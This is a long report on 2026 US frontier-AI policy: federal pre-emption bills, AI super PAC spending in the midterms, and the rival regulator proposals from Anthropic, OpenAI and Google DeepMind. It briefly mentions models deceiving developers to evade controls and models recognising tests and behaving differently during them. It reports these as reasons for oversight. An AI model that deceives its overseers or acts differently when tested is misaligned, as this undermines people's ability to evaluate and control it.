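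Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the federal draft would achieve more than the state laws it borrowed from, because a federal agency could write detailed rules and enforce them. In Illinois, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. xAI can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework with very little in it. But Bullock found that the federal draft left unclear what would happen to a company that hired an auditor and then ignored the advice.

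In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how companies sell AI and how people use it. Bullock doubts that courts would treat development separately from sale and use. He cites another Supreme Court case about California pork, in which the court struck down a state ban on selling certain meat. The ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law that made chatbot companies protect children if the companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock concludes that the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would also block laws that states might need from 2027 through 2029.

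### Floor and ceiling

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress did.

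California's AB 2013 requires companies of any size that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of their training data. If a federal law required only large frontier developers to publish information, and only about safety, but let states require more, California could keep AB 2013. A photographer could still look up what sort of pictures a start-up had used to train its image generator, and the state could later require more detail.

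The Great American AI Act would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. California could not enforce AB 2013 for three years, and start-ups would have no federal duty in its place. Trahan's office presented this as relief for open-source projects and small companies, which must comply with AB 2013 just as OpenAI does. That may be sensible policy, but California's legislature considered the question and decided otherwise.

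### The reaction to the draft

House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026)). Bullock replied that no stronger federal framework was on offer. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies. They also said it gave billionaires free rein, overlooking its audits and fines. The consumer group Public Citizen objected on more practical grounds, saying the duties would be "just words on paper" without enough federal staff to enforce them.

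Republicans were divided too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called pre-emption a "non-starter", and the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

OpenAI was the most favourable of the frontier developers that commented publicly. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it called the sponsors' work "a productive step forward" and said many of the provisions deserved support. This was a real change from 2025, because the draft would have made outside audits compulsory for OpenAI. The company's priorities had changed less. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found that the federal framework OpenAI had proposed for itself and its rivals described pre-emption far more fully than the methods for testing models.

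The policy director of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. NetChoice may not speak for every member on this, but the complaint is consistent with Meta's opposition to any review before release. Anthropic had said when it endorsed SB 53 that it would prefer a federal standard, and in June 2026 it published its own plan for a federal regulator.

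### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which kept the frontier-model rules and dropped most of the rest. It sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million, it must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit. If its spending exceeds $10 billion and its revenue exceeds $5 billion, a licensed outside body must judge whether the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The spending test would cover most well-funded laboratories with few customers, which the revenue threshold in the state laws can miss.

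The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's training, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. This power is weaker than requiring prior approval, since a company could release a model without asking anyone, but stronger than anything in the state laws.

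No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which would protect companies from improvised decisions. In June the government had used export controls to bar foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thought the legal basis was questionable and noted that Anthropic received no due process.

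The pre-emption clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate uses of AI and apply general laws. California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because the summary of training data it requires has little to do with catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

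Those three states would lose more in one respect than under the June draft, because the new limit on state laws has no expiry date. The bill sets no delay for pre-emption, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks, so for several months neither state nor federal law might require a company to have a safety plan. Read literally, the clause on incidents would also stop states from requiring incident reports from developers too small to fall under the federal reporting duty.

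Several critics of the June draft viewed the FRONTIER Act more favorably. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it "meaningfully better", though both wanted further changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Rep. Lori Trahan's office included all three comments in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill that contains none from a frontier developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. TechNet, an association of technology executives, supported a federal framework in principle and called the June draft a constructive starting point.

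The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the next Congress to want heavier regulation than Trump does, and he could veto any bill it passes. The state laws remain in force until Congress and the president agree on a bill.

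## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Who sits in Congress largely determines whether federal law replaces state AI laws. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal law to replace state AI laws, while Public First wants stricter rules.

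### Leading the Future

Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic one, launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. They modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones. The Next Web (2026) reported that Leading the Future supports candidates who favour what it calls a "responsible national framework" for AI and opposes those who would undermine one.

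The network has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. In October 2026 it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Four people gave almost all the money the super PACs have disclosed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These gifts total $75 million of the $80.8 million recorded by December 2026 in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings.

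In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), which covers only the lead committee, listed receipts of $25.2 million for the first quarter and $51.1 million in cash on 31 March. Unpaid pledges and gifts to the nonprofit may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check the gifts.

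By December the network had spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent, $8.2 million, went almost entirely to defeating one Democrat, Alex Bores. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

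### Public First, Anthropic and Meta

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. The nonprofit has three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. On 30 June 2026, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

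Both networks accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. They differ most over state laws. Public First Action opposes federal pre-emption of these laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, Anthropic (2026) said when it gave the group $20 million on 12 February.

Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. It said that Public First Action could use both donations only for public education and policy work, and not to influence any election. The donations can still free up money for elections, because they can pay for education that other donors would have had to fund. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by 30 September, about three-quarters of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Public First Action does not have to disclose who supplied that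 money.

Individual gifts to the super PACs are public. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). He and four other Anthropic employees gave about $3.1 million of the $4.9 million the super PAC had raised by 30 September, according to Transformer's list of its largest donors.

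Meta concentrated on state elections, where legislators were writing the laws it objected to. By February 2026 it had put $65 million into super PACs in its own name, its largest political effort yet. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* lists four committees. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. The American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee were set up in autumn 2025. The first spending went to Republicans in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres, and to at least four legislative races in Illinois. Meta presented the California effort as a response to a flood of burdensome AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

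### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is safely Democratic, so the June primary would decide the winner. Bores campaigned on his background as a computer engineer, his state law and a promise of federal safeguards.

Leading the Future made Bores its first major target. It had spent $1.1 million against him by 19 February, when Public First's Democratic committee entered the race with $450,000 in his support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The attacks focused mainly on issues other than AI safety. Think Big's advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to US immigration authorities. Bores answered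 that he had left because of Palantir's immigration work. This was an odd criticism from the network, since one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

By the primary on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent a little over $8 million against Bores. The total spent in support of him depends on which groups are counted. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, and Stan put it at about $15 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported nearly $19 million from three AI-focused PACs. By any of these counts, the AI groups supporting Bores outspent those opposing him by a wide margin.

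Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39.1 percent to 35.0 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and was his chosen successor, which could explain the four-point margin without help from Leading the Future. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the network a winner who opposed regulation.

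The spending against Bores may have been meant to influence other politicians. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, argued before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Bores had also warned that the spending would deter other legislators, Newsday (2026) reported. Any deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. But future sponsors of safety bills can also see that the network defending Bores outspent the one opposing him, and Illinois's governor signed a stricter law than New York's two weeks after Bores lost. Bores said afterwards that the race had brought a latent issue to the forefront of politics.

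### Results in the primaries and in November

The networks had mixed results in the other primaries. AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois in March, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). In the Texas runoffs on 26 May, all four AI-backed candidates won, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Public First supported three of them and Leading the Future supported one, so the results did not clearly favor either view of regulation. In June, after 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending.

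Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres.

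The network spent heavily on only one competitive race in November, putting $5.2 million over the whole campaign into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including some that Public First had backed.

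The election is hard to read as a vote on AI, because living costs, corruption and President Trump were also prominent issues. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, but a voter who does not want a data centre nearby may have no opinion about whether Congress should override California's SB 53. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring faster AI adoption. That figure means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, most of whom may have had similar records.

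Win rates are an even worse guide to influence. White's *Election results*, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money, covers the primaries for 88 seats on the November ballot. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, yet 28 percent of the money went to the losing side. They spent little to win races where the outcome was never in much doubt and lost some of the expensive ones. A super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Such spending can still be useful to donors, since a safe incumbent who remembers their help may later sit on the committee that writes an AI bill.

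A victory also gives the winner no mandate on AI if voters never heard about the issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". He won his primary. The better test will be how the members each network supported vote on a pre-emption bill, and whether they would have voted differently without the money.

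By autumn the money had become a liability for some candidates. In September about 100 Democratic campaign staff signed a letter asking party leaders to refuse donations from Leading the Future. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Brockman's pledge and OpenAI's employees

Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but the money did not arrive.

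Many OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the ways the super PAC had used its money. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a blog post on the subject before the company published it, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

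About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce the decision publicly, and it became known only on 30 September, when The New York Times reported the message, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

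Some OpenAI employees backed the other side. In July they promised a combined total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) described a split inside the company that put these donors on the same side as OpenAI's direct competitor. Their pledge was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given, so it mattered mostly as a protest. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. His own message supports that account, since the only reason he gave was the effect on the company.

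OpenAI's June post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), distinguished personal from corporate giving. OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. Employees could donate as they liked, but in doing so they spoke only for themselves. The company said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations, and that "no outside political group" represented its opinions.

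Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and the company could hardly forbid him to. But as president he helps set OpenAI's policy, unlike an ordinary employee, and the Brockmans supplied almost a third of the network's disclosed money. OpenAI had also asked the White House in March 2025 for pre-emption, the network's central aim. A legislator deciding whether to oppose Leading the Future had good reason to think that doing so might displease OpenAI's leadership, regardless of the blog post.

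OpenAI promised to make its case in its own name, and it does so partly through registered lobbyists. According to federal disclosure filings for 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia fell in between. These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, from taxes to chip exports, and companies need not say in the filings which side of a bill they took. The Brockmans' $25 million was about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

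### Two readings of the spending

Critics on the left see the election money as proof that the calls for oversight were insincere. An opinion article in Common Dreams treats Leading the Future and OpenAI's lobbying as a single strategy to promote OpenAI's self-interested account of AI. On this view, executives call for regulation in speeches and then fund campaigns against the politicians who write it.

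The donors say they don't oppose regulation itself, only having fifty different sets of rules. Some evidence supports this. In May 2026 American Mission spent $260,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, who ten days later released a draft federal bill that combined pre-emption of state laws with compulsory outside audits. A group that wanted no regulation at all would have had reason to avoid him, though he had also supported the 2025 moratorium.

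The campaign against Bores fits the defence less well. He was leaving the state legislature to run for Congress, where he would have helped to write the national rule that Leading the Future says it wants. If the network objected only to a patchwork of state laws, it would have had little reason to oppose his move to Congress. Its spending makes more sense as opposition to the kind of national rule he would have supported, or as a warning to legislators in other states.

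OpenAI's position has since moved away from the network's. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed the company in September to supporting mandatory national safety requirements, and state legislation until Congress acts. If OpenAI keeps to that, the charge of contradiction applies more to what Brockman paid for in 2025 than to what the company now asks for. Brockman has stopped giving, but the network still had just over $20 million after the election.

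Anthropic's spending is easier to reconcile with its public statements. It told Congress in 2025 not to remove state laws before passing federal ones, and it then funded a group with the same position. Anthropic said in February that the policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. But it also has a commercial interest in them. Like SB 53, they would burden less careful competitors more than Anthropic itself, and the tighter chip export controls on the group's agenda would hold back its Chinese rivals.

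Anthropic is more political than OpenAI if judged by corporate giving, which is OpenAI's own test. Anthropic has put $40 million of its own money into an advocacy group with affiliated super PACs, while OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC. Anthropic's employees also hold shares in the company, so their personal gifts deserve the same scepticism as Brockman's. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC for Senate races. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that Brown had not previously given to Republicans and that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration.

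Anthropic announced both gifts and the limits on their use. It is more open to criticism over the group that received them, which campaigns for transparency from AI developers but keeps most of its own donors secret. Build American AI, on the other side of the dispute, also keeps most of its donors secret, but it does not call for others to disclose more.

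## The 2026 plans for a US regulator of frontier AI

While the super PACs fought over who would write federal AI law, the heads of three frontier developers published proposals for what it should contain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in June 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI in June and July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 14 July. All wanted outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. In the same weeks, the Trump administration restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it had no statute for the purpose.

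### OpenAI's April paper and "regulatory nihilism"

On 6 April, OpenAI had published a broader, thirteen-page paper on how society should prepare for superintelligence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the proposals included a public wealth fund, fast-response safety-net programmes and quicker expansion of the electricity grid. OpenAI also suggested shorter working weeks, as well as audits and incident reports for AI. Altman compared the package to the New Deal.

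Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that changes this large need a great deal of political work and will not happen just because a company has described them. On that reading, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Leicht wanted the industry to put its lobbyists and campaign money behind such an agenda. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she had heard the same ideas at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode liked the suggestions on audits and incident reports, but he also pointed out that OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Alex Bores.

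OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to improve on them. That excuses their vagueness but doesn't answer Leicht's complaint about effort. OpenAI gave a better answer eight weeks later, when it published a blueprint for federal law with specific duties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it "exceeds expectations a lot". OpenAI is asking Congress for compulsory testing, so "nihilism" is the wrong word for the company. The charge still has some force against the economic ideas, which the blueprint did little to advance.

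### Amodei's case for going beyond transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in 2025 were no longer enough, because the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was how well Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He added that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country full of geniuses.

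Mythos is good evidence for one of the four risks his plan covers. He was still forecasting the other three, as he had been in 2024, when he thought it was too early for detailed rules. The transparency laws had also had little time to produce the evidence he wanted, since California's had been in force for only five months. The argument from timing is stronger. A regulator needs years to hire staff and develop tests, so a legislature that waits for an AI-assisted biological attack will start too late.

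Anthropic (2026) filled in the details of the essay's plan in a legislative framework released at the same time. The rules would cover a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would have to test its models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would have to publish the results when it released a model, and publish a report on its overall level of risk every six months.

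An independent evaluator would then check the company's work by examining its best models and unredacted reports and questioning its staff. The evaluator would say in a published review whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. The company would also have to protect its models against theft by outsiders and employees, and report serious incidents within fifteen days. These would include a model deceiving the company to get around its controls, if this happened outside a test and raised the risk of catastrophe.

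Amodei wrote in the essay that the release of a model that fails high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". In the softer framework, Anthropic offers several options for the blocking power and suggests that legislators could start with a "lighter-touch model". An agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use.

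Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism, and the framework suggests several ways to provide it. The agency would have to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard, and companies could appeal quickly. Legislators could also make the agency go to court for each order, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under that last option, the agency could do nothing if an evaluator wrongly cleared a dangerous model.

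The framework does not require a company to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei as wanting an agency that can block a release "from Day 1". That description fits his essay better than it fits his company's proposed law.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would recommend precautions, and the company would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. CAISI could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Separately, assessors certified by CAISI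 would periodically examine developers, starting with their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse or revoke licences. Three years later, when models were far more capable, OpenAI proposed an agency without either power. It argued that CAISI is new and should take on duties only as it gets the money and staff to perform them. It also preferred several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". An understaffed licensing agency would hold up every release, but that is a reason to add licensing powers later, and OpenAI left them out altogether.

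A published warning would still have some effect, because a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to explain its decision to customers and perhaps to a court. OpenAI helped preserve that legal risk by opposing "blanket safe harbors" from liability, two months after it had supported the Illinois bill that would have blocked many lawsuits over catastrophes.

OpenAI wanted the federal framework, once in place, to replace state laws on the same risks. Until then, it was content for states to copy one another's laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security decisions or highly technical reviews.

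Altman's own proposal was an international forum to set standards for advanced models. The heads of the laboratories and several governments discussed the idea at a G7 lunch on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and Altman set it out in the Financial Times two weeks later. The forum would agree on standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quoted him. Reece (2026) reproduced a passage in which Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

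Unlike his 2023 plan, this one offers countries access to frontier models if they accept the rules, though China would have less reason to join because it has its own developers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the companies' offer only if civil society helped set the standards and somebody could enforce them.

### Hassabis's standards body

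In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers pay for it, most must belong to it by law, and it can fine or expel them. The AI body's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

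The rules would cover any model that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks that the body kept up to date. Unlike a compute threshold, this test would not go out of date as training methods changed, but a developer could try to avoid the rules by making its model score just below the cutoff. Hassabis hoped that the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" would discourage this.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily hand over models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. This requirement for prior approval makes his plan the strictest of the three, although it starts with no binding power. He also allowed for the body to coordinate a slowdown. He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year (*Google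 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block endorsed Hassabis's plan, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk praised it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

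By Lancieri and Zingales's "screaming test", applause from the companies facing regulation is a bad sign, though they may have applauded only because the first stage is voluntary and gives them nothing to object to yet. A more specific worry is that a body for frontier AI would depend on perhaps half a dozen large payers, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and no single firm pays enough to threaten it. The AI body's fees would therefore have to be compulsory and out of the companies' control. Even with its broad membership, FINRA has missed serious misconduct. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that several people had warned it or its predecessor about the financier Allen Stanford years before his multibillion-dollar fraud collapsed.

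### The three plans compared

The plans would have different effects on the company in the earlier example, which wants to release a model on 1 March that finds software flaws better than any earlier one. Under Anthropic's framework, the company could release the model that day along with its own test results, and an agency might restrict the model later if an evaluator found the risk too high. Under OpenAI's blueprint, it would have to let CAISI test the model first, but it could still release it on 1 March if CAISI advised against it. Under Hassabis's plan, it would hand the model over for testing around 30 January. It could ignore a bad result in the voluntary stage, but in the mandatory stage one would keep the model off the American market.

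| | Amodei and Anthropic | Altman and OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator or a government agency | CAISI, with certified outside assessors | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who sets standards | A government agency | CAISI at home, a US-led forum abroad | The standards body, under federal oversight |
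| Who can block a model | An agency or a court, in defined cases | Nobody under the US blueprint | Nobody at first, later the standards body |
| What triggers the rules | More than 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Being among the "most capable" models, with the threshold left open | Benchmark scores |
| State law | Stays unless federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal, and then gives way only narrowly | Gives way where it covers the same risks | Not addressed |

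### How well the aviation comparison holds up

Amodei thinks frontier AI now resembles "cars, airplanes, or drugs", and picks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model for a regulator. The United States regulates these three products differently. Carmakers certify their own cars, and the government can order a recall if it finds a defect. Drug companies must show officials that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Aircraft also need approval before they carry passengers, but the manufacturer does much of the checking. Anthropic's framework is closer to the way cars are regulated, because it lets a company release a model first and holds the company accountable afterward.

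Before the FAA certifies a new aircraft design, it agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. The manufacturer then supplies calculations, laboratory tests and flight tests. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each aircraft it produces. A new design usually takes between five and nine years to certify. In its guidance, the FAA asks that the worst kinds of failure have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

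Aircraft engineers know how often a sensor or a pump fails and can calculate the chance that several will fail together. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. Testers can report that they spent thousands of hours trying to get past a model's safeguards and did not fully succeed, which is useful but doesn't establish how likely somebody else is to succeed next month. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which an aircraft cannot do.

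The law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's own employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the design best, and the agency could not easily replace them. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI regulator would find it even harder to do the work in-house, because there are fewer people to hire and the laboratories pay them very well.

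The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail. Boeing presented the aircraft as an update of a 1960s design, which spared it from some newer rules. It added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software more powerful, and key FAA staff did not understand how much it had changed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act for it.

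Anthropic's plan is stricter about delegation than the FAA's practice, since evaluators would be barred from having a financial interest in the developer. But the FAA's own staff were independent, and they still missed the danger in Boeing's case because they did not know what to ask about. AI developers also change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Anthropic would require a new public assessment when a model is "materially more capable" than the last one or has weaker safeguards. The developer would normally be the first to decide whether a change was material, which is the kind of judgement Boeing made about MCAS.

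The 737 MAX also showed that the power to stop a product helps only if the agency is willing to use it. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many other countries had already done so. An AI regulator would come under similar pressure not to act if the model belonged to a leading American company in a race with China.

### Faster approval for drugs

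Amodei takes nearly the opposite view of products that AI helps to create, where he worries more about regulators "slowing down progress" than about their missing a risk. His main example is medicine, where he expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects. Testing and approval usually take seven or eight years, and he thinks the new drugs will overwhelm the approval system unless it is reformed.

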